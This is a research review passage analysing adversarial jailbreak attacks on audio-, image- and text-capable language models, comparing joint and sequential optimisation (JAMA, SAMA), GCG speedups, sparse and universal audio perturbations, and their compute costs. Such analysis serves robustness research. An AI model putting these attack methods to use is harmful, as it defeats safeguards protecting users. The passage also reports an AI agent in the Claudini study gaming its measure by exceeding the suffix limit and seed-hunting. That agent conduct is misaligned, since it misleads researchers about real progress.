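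The team also tested whether the two perturbations have to be optimised together. They paired a suffix from GCG with an image from a separate image attack, and compared this pair with their jointly optimised one on five models that neither attack had used in its search. The jointly optimised pair did better on all five. This suggests that joint optimisation works better than combining two independent attacks, although the joint method also included extra steps meant to help its perturbations work on other models.

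### When speech and on-screen text agree

Chen and Ghadiyaram tested whether two inputs pushing a model towards the same wrong answer are more effective than one. They added a synthetic voice, on-screen text or both to a video, each naming the same wrong answer, and measured how often the model then gave that answer. For example, a video might show a cat while the voice and the text both call it a horse. The study used no gradients, so it can't show how well optimised noise works.

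The table gives the share of answers that matched the planted one, for questions about what the video shows and questions about what it sounds like:

| Model | Question about | Speech only | On-screen text only | Both, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | picture | 24.3% | 50.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | sound | 34.9% | 46.2% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | picture | 2.4% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
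| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | sound | 6.2% | 10.2% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | picture | 0.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | sound | 6.7% | 12.2% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | picture | 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | sound | 1.7% | 2.6% | 5.7% |

On Qwen2.5-Omni, speech and on-screen text reinforced each other. Together they misled the model on 83% of picture questions, compared with about 62% expected if they had worked independently and either one had been enough. Against the stronger Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding speech to the on-screen text gave no gain on picture questions. It still helped on sound questions, but the 17.7% success rate on Gemini 3.7 Flash is about what two independent signals would produce.

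When the voice and the text named different wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Omni gave each one well under 83% of the time. On sound questions, it gave the spoken answer 21.2% of the time and the written answer 27.1%, both lower than when that signal appeared alone. On picture questions, it gave the written answer 57.6% of the time, slightly more than without the voice.

Conflicting signals still lowered the model's accuracy on picture questions by 56 points, compared with 60 for matching signals and 35 for on-screen text alone. So agreement between the inputs matters a lot to an attacker who wants one particular answer, but much less to one who would accept any error. In a joint jailbreak, the attacker wants a particular answer, and JAMA's shared loss pushes both inputs towards the same target response.

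Chen and Ghadiyaram also had Qwen2.5-Omni choose a task for a simulated robot from camera images and a spoken instruction. A misleading voice made it choose the attacker's task in 50 of 200 trials, and adding matching text to the camera image raised this to 140. A harmless sentence added in the same ways never led it to choose the attacker's task, so merely adding speech and text wasn't enough. But the experiment had no trials with the misleading text alone, and the text may have caused most of the increase without the voice.

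## What is gained and lost by optimising one modality after the other?

JAMA spends most of its computation scoring candidate suffixes with the sound present. Krishnan and colleagues therefore built SAMA (Sequential Audio-text Multimodal Attack), which first runs GCG for 1,000 steps on the typed requests alone and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. It then adds the sound and runs PGD for 1,000 steps with that suffix fixed. In their tests, SAMA took a quarter to a sixth of JAMA's computing time, but its success rate was about 10 percentage points lower on average.

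The idea for SAMA came when Krishnan plotted the loss curves of JAMA and GCG on one slide to save space and noticed that JAMA's early curve resembled GCG's. The team reasoned that if JAMA already improves the text first and the audio later, an attack could optimise them one after the other. They expected SAMA to be faster but weaker than JAMA, and were surprised that it sometimes beat JAMA.

### How close SAMA comes to JAMA

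The team compared the two schemes at several suffix lengths, always with the longest sound from the JAMA tests. Each scheme made 1,000 text updates and 1,000 audio updates. The gap in success rates shrank as the suffix grew, and the rates were similar when both the suffix and the sound were long.

Some of that shrinking may be a ceiling effect. GCG alone reached 90.9% on Qwen2 Audio, so JAMA and SAMA have little room to differ if both do at least as well. The gap would narrow on such a model even if JAMA kept finding better pairs of suffix and sound.

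The two schemes also ended with similar training losses. SAMA's loss flattened within a few hundred steps of text search and began to fall again at step 1,000, when the audio search started. But the loss covers only the training requests, so schemes with similar losses can still differ by 10 points on new requests.

The team measured the time saving with 8 suffix tokens and 4 seconds of audio, on one H100 graphics processor. They found near-equal success rates with longer suffixes and longer audio. Because the settings differ, the two results together don't show that optimising one modality after the other is as good as JAMA in a quarter of the time.

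SAMA's clearest advantage over JAMA was on Gemma 3N with telephone speech as the base sound, where its success rate was about 20 points higher at the best settings. Since JAMA's rate can't be below zero, SAMA's must have been at least about 20%, compared with only 3% for text alone. JAMA did well on Gemma 3N only with music. SAMA's result suggests that JAMA did poorly with speech partly because of its search, though speech may also be a poor carrier for attacks on this model.

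JAMA could in principle have found any solution that SAMA finds, because both choose from the same suffixes and perturbations under the same limits. They differ only in how they search. An evaluator who ran only JAMA on Gemma 3N with telephone speech would have underestimated the model's vulnerability by about 20 points, so a low JAMA success rate is weak evidence of robustness until someone has tried another schedule.

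### Where the saving comes from

The 2NL rule gives a rough estimate of the saving. The unit here is the computation needed to pass one token forward through the language model once. In this example, the request, suffix and target response total 60 tokens, and the audio adds 100, about four seconds of sound in Qwen2.5-Omni. Scoring 32 candidates takes 32 forward passes, and computing the gradient takes the same amount of computation as three more.

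- A JAMA step takes 35 × 160 = 5,600 units.
- A SAMA text step takes 35 × 60 = 2,100 units, because the sound is absent.
- A SAMA audio step takes 3 × 160 = 480 units, because it has no candidates to score.

One text step and one audio step of SAMA together take 2,580 units of computation, so JAMA takes about 2.2 times as much. The number of requests doesn't affect this ratio. The ratio is also 2.2 with twice as much audio (200 tokens) and a suffix of 64 tokens instead of 8 (11,060 units for JAMA and 5,008 for SAMA). The estimated saving should therefore hold at the longer settings where SAMA nearly matches JAMA.

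The saving comes from leaving out the sound, and taking turns would not produce it alone. The same arithmetic gives the computation for one text update and one audio update under other schedules:

| Schedule | Units |
|---|---|
| Both in the same step (JAMA) | 5,600 |
| Text without sound, then audio (SAMA) | 2,580 |
| Audio without a suffix, then text with the sound | 6,056 |
| Alternating, with both inputs always present | 6,080 |

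Optimising the audio first saves no computation, because the text search must then score every candidate with the audio included. Alternating between text and audio takes slightly more computation than JAMA, which gets both gradients from one backward pass.

SAMA's first stage is GCG alone, so the whole attack takes only about 23% more computation than GCG. Comparing SAMA's success rates after the first stage and at the end therefore comes close to the test that JAMA lacks, which would compare the joint attack with the text-only attack at equal computation. Also measuring the success rate of the finished suffix with the unaltered sound would supply the missing control for unoptimised sound.

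### Why the measured saving is larger

The measured saving was four- to sixfold, about two to three times the estimate, so the estimate must omit something that matters.

The computation needed for the gradient is not the explanation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts a backward pass at about twice the computation of a forward pass, but that figure is for training. Training needs gradients for both the weights and the inputs, according to *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for code. *TESSERA v2* (2026) uses the same accounting for models of satellite data and counts each of the two as equal to the forward pass. An attacker does not change the weights and needs only the input gradient, so a gradient step should take about as much computation as two forward passes instead of three. JAMA then takes 34 × 160 = 5,440 units and SAMA 34 × 60 + 2 × 160 = 2,360, which raises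 the ratio only to 2.3.

Attention adds little computation for short inputs, although the amount grows with input length. *Scaling Laws* estimates the extra FLOPs per token as twice the product of the number of layers, the number of tokens and the width of the model. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, an input of 160 tokens adds about 42 million FLOPs per token, compared with 14 billion for the rest of the computation.

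The audio encoder is a better candidate. The estimate treats the sound as 100 ready-made tokens, but the encoder has to compute them from the waveform. Suppose one encoding takes as much computation as 200 language-model tokens. The effect depends on whether the software encodes the sound again for every candidate:

| How the software encodes the sound | JAMA | SAMA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Again for each of the 32 candidates | 12,600 | 3,180 | 4.0 |
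| Once for all 32 candidates | 6,400 | 3,180 | 2.0 |

Repeated encoding could therefore explain a fourfold saving, or a sixfold one if each encoding took as much computation as processing about 580 tokens. If the software encodes the sound only once per step, the encoder makes the saving harder to explain. Krishnan and colleagues do not say whether they encoded the sound once per step or repeatedly.

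An audio encoder usually has far fewer parameters than the language model, so encoding four seconds of sound alone might not take that much computation. Padding could increase the computation, though. Qwen2-Audio's encoder comes from Whisper, which works on 30-second windows, so the encoder may process an input more than seven times as long as the clip.

Computing time also depends on factors that FLOP counts don't include. Inputs with sound need more memory, which may force the software to score candidates in smaller batches, but any fixed delay per pass would narrow the gap between the schemes. Different models also turn four seconds of audio into different numbers of tokens, which may be one reason the saving varied. Without a breakdown of the running time, the four- to sixfold figure describes one team's software on one processor, and only about a factor of two follows from the design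 of the attack.

### When the order matters

A function of two variables shows what a sequential search can miss:

f(x, y) = x² + y² + 2cxy − 2x − 2y

Let x stand for the text and y for the sound, and let f be the loss. The number c sets how strongly the best value of one variable depends on the other. The search starts with both at zero, finds the best x, and then finds the best y without changing x again:

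| c | After optimising x | After optimising y | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1.25 | −1.33 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −3.25 | −4 |

At c = 0 the variables don't interact, so the order makes no difference. At c = 0.5 their effects partly overlap. The search first sets x to 1, which is best while y is zero, and then sets y to 0.5, which is best for that x. The true minimum has both at two thirds. Optimising x again moves it to 0.75 and lowers f to −1.31, and each further update removes three quarters of the remaining gap between f and its minimum.

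At c = −0.5, each variable makes the other more useful, and the sequential search loses much more. It fixes x at 1, but the best value is 2 when y can change too.

Krishnan and colleagues believe that text and audio perturb "complementary components" of the model's decision boundary. If so, a sequential search should lose most where the two inputs reinforce each other most. They saw the clearest joint gains on the Qwen models at suffix lengths of 4 and 8 tokens, and SAMA trailed JAMA by more with shorter suffixes. This is consistent with the example with negative c, but a ceiling effect at longer suffixes could also explain it.

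### Tokens can trap a search

The function above is a smooth bowl for these values of c, so alternating for long enough always reaches the minimum. A language model's loss has many local minima. *A flexible block-coordinate forward-backward algorithm for non-smooth and non-convex optimization* (Briceño-Arias, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for problems of this kind, updating groups of variables in turn leads to a critical point under certain conditions. At a critical point, no small change gives a first-order improvement, but a much lower value may exist elsewhere.

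Their theorem lets a method update one group more often than another, as long as it returns to every group in each cycle. SAMA never returns to the text, so it doesn't meet this condition. JAMA does, but it isn't covered either, because the theorem assumes that the part of the objective linking the groups is differentiable in all of them, and tokens can only be swapped. GCG also sometimes accepts a swap that raises the loss.

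The toy suffixes from the earlier examples can show how a search gets stuck. Suppose an attacker could tune a sound to each of two suffixes, with these invented losses:

| Suffix | No sound | Sound tuned to "lamp river" | Sound tuned to "river seven" |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp river | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| river seven | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

SAMA's text search picks "lamp river", which has the lower loss without sound, and the audio search then reduces the loss to 1.2. Searching the text again doesn't help, because "river seven" has a loss of 1.5 with the current sound. The best pair of text and sound has a loss of 0.8, but reaching it requires changing both together or going through a pair with a higher loss.

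JAMA scores suffixes while the sound is still changing, so it might move to "river seven" before the sound has adapted to "lamp river". It might also settle on a suffix that happened to suit the initial random noise. The better scheme can therefore vary with the model, the base sound and the random seed.

### Do text and audio updates work against each other?

Krishnan and colleagues suggest that SAMA sometimes does better because it avoids interactions between the gradients, such as "opposing GCG/PGD gradients", but they leave testing this explanation to future work.

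The two gradients can't literally oppose each other, because one describes changes to tokens and the other changes to audio samples. But two updates that each help on their own can still interfere when made together. In the function above, with c = 0.5 and both variables starting at zero, the best value for either variable is 1 if the other stays at zero. Moving both to 1 at once gives f = −1, which is no better than moving x alone and worse than the −1.25 from optimising one after the other.

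JAMA avoids the simplest form of this conflict by updating the audio before it scores the suffixes, though a new suffix could still undo the progress made in earlier audio steps.

Small wins for SAMA may also be chance. If each scheme's average over five seeds had a standard error of 3.5 points, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 5 points, so a 5-point lead could easily be chance but a 20-point lead would be unlikely to be. SAMA's suffix may also work better on new requests because the search could not fit it to one particular sound. Comparing the training losses on Gemma 3N would help to distinguish these explanations. If SAMA's loss was lower than JAMA's, JAMA's search had got stuck. If it was no lower, SAMA's advantage arose only on new requests.

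The closest evidence on clashing perturbations comes from images and text. In *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) changed one word of a caption and slightly changed the pixels of its image, then measured the direction in which each change moved the model's joint representation of the pair. When they made the two changes independently, the angle between the directions ranged from 0 to 180 degrees, so some pairs of changes moved the representation in nearly opposite directions. Their method, Co-Attack, changes the text first and then fits the image to the altered text. With it, most angles were below 90 degrees.

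They also compared success rates on visual entailment, a task in which the model decides whether an image supports a sentence:

| Model | Image only | Both, independently | Both, text first (Co-Attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 77.3% | 70.6% | 79.3% |
| TCL | 72.5% | 66.5% | 76.4% |

Changing both inputs independently did worse than the image-only baseline on both models, but in other tests in the same paper it beat changing only one input. Co-Attack didn't always do better than independent changes. When ALBEF had to find the right caption for MSCOCO images, the attack succeeded 60.5% of the time with independent changes and 58.8% with Co-Attack.

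These results only weakly support the idea of opposing gradients in JAMA. Zhang and colleagues measured shifts in representations, not gradients, and they computed each independent attack without reference to the other, whereas JAMA's two searches share a loss. The study is better evidence for the design of SAMA's second stage, which also fits the continuous input to text that has already changed.

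### Schedules for images and text

Zhang and colleagues and Krishnan and colleagues both start with the text, but the first group does so because they consider discrete text hard to optimise and want the image to adapt to it, while the second considers text easy because GCG's loss falls so quickly. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) supports the view that text is harder. On MiniGPT-4, a text search with 12 times the computation lowered the loss less than an image search did, even when the image search was limited to changing each pixel by 16/255 of its range. That study appeared shortly before GCG, and a better text search might have narrowed the gap. The early drop in JAMA's loss may therefore reflect the tight limit on its audio perturbation and the many candidates tested per GCG step, rather than an advantage of discrete inputs.

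Two attacks described earlier use other schedules. Wang, Ji and colleagues first optimise the image for 5,000 steps with no text, then optimise image and suffix together for 2,000 steps with an "image-text attack ratio" of 10. This probably means one suffix update for every ten image updates, or about 200 in total. With 250 candidates per update, the attack would evaluate 50,000 candidates per request, instead of the 500,000 needed to update the suffix at every step.

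They report no results for other ratios, so it is unclear whether 10 is a good choice or only one that keeps the computation manageable. The 4-point gain from their image-first stage may not be due to the order, because that stage also has a different objective and adds 5,000 steps.

Wang, Hu and colleagues alternate. In each of 50 rounds, they take 50 steps on the image with the suffix fixed and then 20 steps on the suffix with the image fixed. The numbers of updates differ widely between these attacks:

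| Attack | Schedule | Text updates | Sound or image updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA | both in every step | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| SAMA | text, then sound | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wang, Ji and colleagues | image, then both | about 200 | 7,000 |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | 50 rounds of image, then text | 1,000 | 2,500 |

The alternating attack did better than an image and suffix made separately, but this doesn't show that 50 rounds are better than one. The attack wasn't compared with a single round of the same total length, or with simultaneous updates.

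*JECA^2* takes much shorter turns, with one image step and one text step in each iteration. It avoids the discrete search by changing the vectors that represent the prompt instead of choosing real tokens. Its success rate levelled off after about 60 iterations. It also uses different loss functions for the image and the text, so it gives little evidence about how long the turns should be when both inputs share a loss function.

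Further turns can make the perturbations less effective on other models. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, examined attacks that stop a model from matching images with their captions. These attacks commonly change the caption, then the image, and then the caption again. They made perturbations on ALBEF with one such attack, SGA, and tested them on a version of CLIP, another image-and-text model. On ALBEF, the third stage lowered the average similarity between image and caption from −0.083 to −0.093, as intended. On CLIP, however, the attack stopped the model from finding the right caption 32.4% of the time with the third stage and 35.7% without it.

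Ren and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the third stage exploits peculiarities of the model on which the attacker runs the search. They conclude that dropping this stage helps all three attacks they tested on average, but their figures support this for only two. Dropping it raises the average of the 12 success rates they report for each attack by 2.9 points for SGA and 0.9 for DRA, but lowers it by 0.3 for SA-AET. It also saves only about 4% to 6% of the running time. The third stage starts again from the original caption, so it discards the first change instead of refining it. Resuming the search from an existing suffix might give different results.

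They also tested the order of the first two stages in their own attack, SimVLA, again with perturbations made on ALBEF:

| Target model | Text first | Image first |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a transformer image encoder | 52.5% | 41.6% |
| CLIP with a convolutional image encoder | 56.7% | 49.9% |
| TCL | 63.7% | 62.4% |

Optimising text first worked better on all three, though only slightly on TCL. Ren and colleagues attribute this to text changes carrying over to other models better than image changes do, so that a changed caption gives the image search a better target. If that is right, the best order depends on which input is stronger in each setting. Text was stronger than audio in Krishnan and colleagues' tests, which would favour SAMA's order, but they did not try the reverse.

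No published study appears to compare simultaneous, sequential and alternating schemes on text and audio at equal computation. Krishnan and colleagues compared only the first two, at equal numbers of updates. By the estimate above, SAMA could have run about 2.2 times as many steps with JAMA's computation. With JAMA's running time, it could have repeated the whole search four to six times from different starting points. Either change might shrink or eliminate the average gap of 10 points. A test of an alternating scheme would need the same budget and several turn lengths, because a poor result with one length could be due more to that length than to the scheme.

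## What else makes the search cheaper?

SAMA takes less computation than JAMA because its text search leaves out the sound. Other speed-ups work on one of the quantities in this equation:

compute per request = (steps × compute per step) / requests served

An attacker can take fewer steps, use less computation per step, or reuse one finished suffix or sound for many requests. None of these reduces the computation per successful attack if the success rate falls in proportion, as when half as many steps give half as many successes.

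### Fewer candidates for the large model

GCG spends most of its computation running candidate suffixes through the target model, and two papers from 2024 reduced the number of those runs. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, had a much smaller model screen the candidates first. The small model scores all of them, while the target model scores only a few chosen at random, the probe set. The software then compares how the two models rank the probe set:

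α = 1 − 3 Σ dᵢ² / (k(k² − 1))

Here k is the number of probes, and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of probe i. The target model then scores only the (1 − α)B/R candidates with the lowest losses on the small model, where B is the number of candidates and R is a fixed reduction factor. Closer agreement therefore means fewer runs of the target model.

Suppose there are 512 candidates and four probes, R is 8, and the two models' rankings of the probes differ only in the order of the top two. The squared differences add up to 2, so α is 1 − 6/60 = 0.9. The target model then scores about 6 candidates in addition to the four probes, for a total of about 10 runs instead of 512. If the rankings were unrelated, α would average 0.5 and the target model would score 32 candidates in addition to the probes. The formula gives an α of 0 only when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other,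 although Zhao and colleagues describe 0 as no agreement.

With GPT-2 as the small model and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the target, the average step fell from 9.2 seconds to 2.6, and from 202 TFLOPs to 41. Adding simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse suffix, cut the step to 1.6 seconds, 5.6 times faster than GCG. Annealing without screening took 2.7 seconds, so screening accounts for only part of that speedup. With screening alone, the success rate rose from 69% to 81%, measured with a list of refusal phrases.

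Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, asked why GCG needs so many candidates in the first place. They found that the gradient's ranking of the shortlisted tokens had almost nothing to do with how much each swap really changed the loss. The agreement was 0.044 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A gradient describes small changes, so its estimate gets worse as the new token's vector gets further from the old one's. They therefore added a penalty for distance:

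adjusted estimate = gradient estimate + λ · (distance between the two token vectors)

This raised the agreement to 0.285. In the toy GCG step from earlier, "leaf seven" had the best gradient estimate but the highest measured loss of the three candidates. Suppose "leaf" is 5 units from "lamp", "river" is 1 unit from both "lamp" and "seven", and λ is 0.2. The estimates become +0.1 for "leaf seven", −0.2 for "river seven" and −0.3 for "lamp river", which puts the candidates in the same order as their measured losses.

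Faster-GCG also tests highly ranked tokens more often, and it never tests the same suffix twice. Only about 6% of GCG's tests are repeats, but when Li and colleagues allowed repeats in Faster-GCG, its success rate dropped to 42%, below GCG's. This is probably because a search that favours highly ranked tokens keeps returning to the same few suffixes.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 2. Two judge models scored the responses, and each request counted with the best of its ten lowest-loss suffixes:

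| Method | Candidates per step | Time per request | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 64 | 7 minutes | 58.2% |
| GCG | 512 | 49 minutes | 65.5% |
| GCG with screening | 64 | 3.4 minutes | 49.4% |
| GCG with screening | 512 | 12 minutes | 56.8% |
| Faster-GCG | 64 | 7 minutes | 66.0% |
| Faster-GCG | 512 | 49 minutes | 67.2% |

Faster-GCG with 64 candidates matches GCG with 512, using 32,000 evaluations per request instead of 256,000. This is the basis for the reported eightfold gain in efficiency, but plain GCG with 64 candidates is just as fast. Faster-GCG scores about 8 points higher than GCG when both use 64 candidates, and under 2 points higher when both use 512. Over five models, the average gain with 64 candidates was 3.7 points.

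Screening looks worse here than in the paper that introduced it. With 512 candidates, it made the search about four times faster, but success fell by 9 points, and plain GCG with 64 candidates did slightly better in less time. The two papers may disagree because a phrase list and judge models score success differently.

The table is also relevant to JAMA's text-only baseline, which tested only 32 candidates per step. GCG did 7 points worse on this model with 64 candidates than with 512, although Krishnan and colleagues also ran twice as many steps.

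### An AI agent rewrites the attack

By 2026 researchers were using AI agents for this kind of work. *Claudini* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a library of 33 published attack methods, their results, and a script that tested any new method with a fixed budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs. That is enough for about 550 steps of GCG in the earlier example with a 7-billion-parameter model and 128 candidates. Over 100 experiments, the agent repeatedly wrote a method, ran it and read the result. Each method had to find a 15-token suffix that makes a model output ten random tokens, so tricks specific to jailbreaking didn't help.

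These are the average losses on target strings that the agent had not seen, where lower is better:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 2 7B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| GCG with screening | 6.68 | 4.12 | 4.10 |
| GCG with tuned settings | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.26 |
| Best published method | 4.05 | 3.41 | 3.23 |
| Best published method after tuning | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.51 |
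| Best method written by the agent | 0.27 | 4.49 | 1.85 |

The agent's method has the lowest average by a wide margin, and it also beat the tuned methods on average over two models that weren't used to develop it. But it did worse than plain GCG on Llama 2, one of the three models the agent worked on, so it isn't a better search for every model.

Automated tuning of GCG's settings also lowered its average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, about level with the best published method at its default settings. When a new attack beats an untuned GCG, the reason may therefore be better settings rather than a better method.

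Faster-GCG did badly in this comparison, with a loss of 10.65 on Qwen2.5-7B against GCG's 7.62. *Claudini* warns that a low rank on random strings doesn't mean a method is weak at jailbreaking. Forcing a model to output random tokens may require larger jumps between tokens than forcing an agreeable phrase, and Faster-GCG penalises large jumps. *Claudini* may also have tested an early version of Faster-GCG, because Li and colleagues have revised their paper.

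The agent's methods also worked on more realistic targets, including GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its methods on a single training request, and the team then tested each method on 40 others. The best methods from two separate runs of the agent succeeded on 75% and 80% of these, compared with 48% for the best published method. The published method had a lower loss on the training request (0.02, against 0.13 for the agent's better method) but a much higher loss on the new ones (0.91 against 0.23). A low loss on one request is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on others.

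According to *Claudini*, the agent mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas. Its best training loss was 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library. In one run against the OpenAI classifier, it ran out of improvements and began to game the measure by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit, searching for lucky random seeds and starting from earlier winning suffixes. This lowered the training loss but didn't help on new requests.

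The fixed budget doesn't include the computation used to invent the method. One hundred experiments at 10¹⁷ FLOPs each take at least 10¹⁹ FLOPs, not counting the agent's own computation. An attacker only has to do this once and can then run the method on any number of models.

### Changing only part of the sound

For audio, Fang and colleagues examined whether the search needs the whole waveform. They measured gradient energy, the sum of the squared gradient entries, in the stretch of waveform behind each audio token. On Qwen3-Omni, where their recordings averaged 60 tokens, the strongest token had 23% of the energy over a whole search and the strongest ten had 92%. About 16% of the tokens were enough to reach 90%, compared with about 12% on Qwen2.5-Omni and 10% on LLaMA-Omni.

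They therefore changed the audio update so that it affects only the strongest tokens:

δ ← clip( δ − η · (M ⊙ g) )

M is a list with a 1 for every sample behind a selected token and a 0 for every other sample, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The search makes a new selection at every step. Updating only the top quarter of the tokens gave the following judged success rates:

| Model | Whole waveform | Top quarter at each step | Whole waveform, pruned afterwards |
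|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 87% | 86% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 65% | 53% | 6% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 71% | 72% | 51% |

For the last column, the team let the search update the whole waveform, then kept the perturbation only in the quarter of tokens with the most gradient energy. The remaining perturbation had almost no effect on the Qwen models, and LLaMA-Omni's 51% is close to its 49% with no attack. The full perturbation evidently depended on many small changes outside those tokens. A search limited to those tokens from the start can find a different solution.

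The 12-point drop on Qwen2.5-Omni may not be typical. On 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, another public collection, that model stayed at 62.5%, while Qwen3-Omni fell from 76.5% to 70%.

Fang and colleagues conclude that updating the whole waveform is largely redundant, but they don't show that updating less of it saves computation. Their algorithm computes the gradient for the entire waveform before applying a mask that selects which parts to update, so a sparse step takes as much computation as a full one. On Qwen3-Omni, the sparse search also needed more steps (323 on average instead of 257), so it used about 26% more computation for nearly the same result.

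The result may also depend on the loose limit on the perturbation, ε, because squaring makes a gradient look more concentrated. Suppose one sample has a gradient of 9 and nine others have a gradient of 1. The first sample has 81 of the total energy (squared gradient) of 90, so a small gradient step that changes only that sample keeps 90% of the expected improvement. But if the search pushes every sample to the limit, the expected improvement is ε times the sum of the gradients, and the first sample supplies only half of it. Fang and colleagues set ε at 0.1, while Krishnan and colleagues set it a hundred times lower. With the lower limit, many more samples could reach it, and leaving some out could lose more of the expected improvement.

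### What stopping early costs

The same study shows how success grows with the number of steps. The search stops once the target opening reaches a chosen average probability per token, ρ. (The average is geometric, so an opening of m tokens then has a probability of at least ρᵐ.) For a 12-token opening, a ρ of 0.9 guarantees a probability of 28%, while 0.7 guarantees only 1.4%. On Qwen3-Omni, with updates to the whole waveform, the results were:

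| ρ | Average steps | Success by phrase list | Judged success | Steps per judged success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 75 | 92% | 32% | 236 |
| 0.8 | 139 | 97% | 66% | 211 |
| 0.9 | 257 | 100% | 87% | 295 |

Without an attack, the model complied with none of these requests. The judged success rate was 32% at 75 steps, 66% at 139 and 87% at 257. Success therefore rose by about 42 points per 100 steps over the first 75 steps, 53 between steps 75 and 139, and 18 between steps 139 and 257.

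The middle setting takes the fewest steps per success. An evaluator who wants to know how badly the model can fail needs the last setting, even though its final 21 points take almost as many steps as the first 66. A phrase list would hide most of this trade-off.

Three averages show the trade-off only roughly, and each recording stops at a different time. The trade-off also varies between models. From the loosest stopping setting to the strictest, the judged success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni was 58%, 67% and 65%, so strict stopping gained little. On LLaMA-Omni it was 50%, 61% and 71%, and the loosest setting was barely better than no attack.

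The search also took fewer steps when the target response was an opening in the model's usual style instead of a standard agreeing phrase.

### One search for many requests

A universal perturbation takes more computation to find, but the attacker can spread it over every request that uses it. Suppose a search averages its loss over Q training requests, and the attacker then uses the result on n requests. If a separate search for one request takes C FLOPs, and the universal search runs for the same number of steps, then

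- separate searches take C per request
- the universal search takes QC/n per request.

A universal search trained on Q requests takes less computation than separate searches for n requests once n is larger than Q. JAMA trains on 8 requests, so the two approaches take the same computation when n is 8. For the 480 test requests, the universal search takes a sixtieth of the computation of separate searches. Generating the responses adds very little in either case.

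The break-even point depends on success rates. If separate searches succeed on 80% of requests and the universal perturbation on 40%, the two approaches use equal computation per success at 16 requests. At 480 requests, the universal search would use a thirtieth as much per success. A universal search may also need more steps than a separate one, because it has to satisfy several requests at once.

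Counting more requests always lowers a universal attack's computation per request, so that figure can be made arbitrarily small. Reporting the search's total computation separately from the number of requests it served is more informative.

### A universal sound in selected frequency bands

Reusing one perturbation on every input has a side effect, which is that it can also spoil the model's ordinary work. Wang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *GRM*, tried to reduce this damage by limiting a universal perturbation to some of the 128 frequency bands in the spectrogram. They score each band k by the ratio

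score(k) = G_adv(k) / (G_asr(k) + ε)

G_adv(k) is the total size of the jailbreak loss's gradient in band k. G_asr(k) is the same quantity for the loss of Whisper, a speech recogniser, on the correct transcript. Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A high score means the band affects the jailbreak a lot and the transcription relatively little. The search then optimises a perturbation in the 48 bands with the highest scores. A second loss term keeps the encoder's representation of the altered speech close to the original.

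They optimised one perturbation on 416 spoken requests and tested it on 104 others, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. They also measured how many words the model got wrong when it transcribed ordinary speech with the perturbation added. These are the results for Qwen2-Audio:

| Perturbation | Success rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 3.0% |
| Unoptimised noise | 21.2% | 3.3% |
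| 48 random bands | 82.7% | 4.1% |
| 48 selected bands | 92.3% | 3.6% |
| All 128 bands | 78.9% | 13.7% |

The narrower perturbation did less damage to transcription and also succeeded more often. The higher success rate is surprising, because a search over all the bands could find the same solution by leaving 80 of them unchanged, so its best possible training loss is no higher. Either the wider search missed good solutions, or it found ones that worked less well on new requests. Wang, Na and colleagues suggest that changing every band pulls the speech away from its original meaning, so the model no longer answers the request.

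Using 48 random bands instead of all 128 lowered the word error rate from 13.7% to 4.1%, so most of the benefit for transcription comes from using fewer bands. It added only 4 successes out of 104, which could easily be chance. Choosing the bands by score added 10, which is most of the gain in success.

Limiting the bands does not work well on every model. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the attack succeeded on only 26% of requests with 96 bands, so the team used all 128. This raised the success rate to 87.5% and the word error rate from 6.3% to 16%. The paper's average success rate of 88.5% over four models therefore includes one model with no limit on bands.

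GRM doesn't report a saving in computation either. Its search goes through the 416 training requests 100 times, which takes 41,600 gradient computations. Scoring the bands adds two for each request, or about 2%. Fang and colleagues' separate searches took 257 steps each on Qwen3-Omni, so 41,600 gradient computations are enough for about 162 of those searches. The two studies used different models and lengths of audio, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how many requests a universal sound may have to be used on before it saves computation.

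### Which of these has anyone tried in a joint attack?

Krishnan and colleagues tested two joint attacks on text and audio, JAMA and SAMA, which each produce one suffix and one sound to reuse across all requests. The attacks otherwise use standard GCG and PGD, without screening, distance penalties, sparse updates or selected bands. The other studies in this section searched over text alone or audio alone, so their gains may not carry over to joint attacks.

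Faster audio updates would barely reduce the computation JAMA needs. In the earlier estimates, computing the gradients takes about 9% of the computation in each step, and scoring the suffixes takes the rest. Eliminating the audio update's computation entirely would therefore save at most about 9%.

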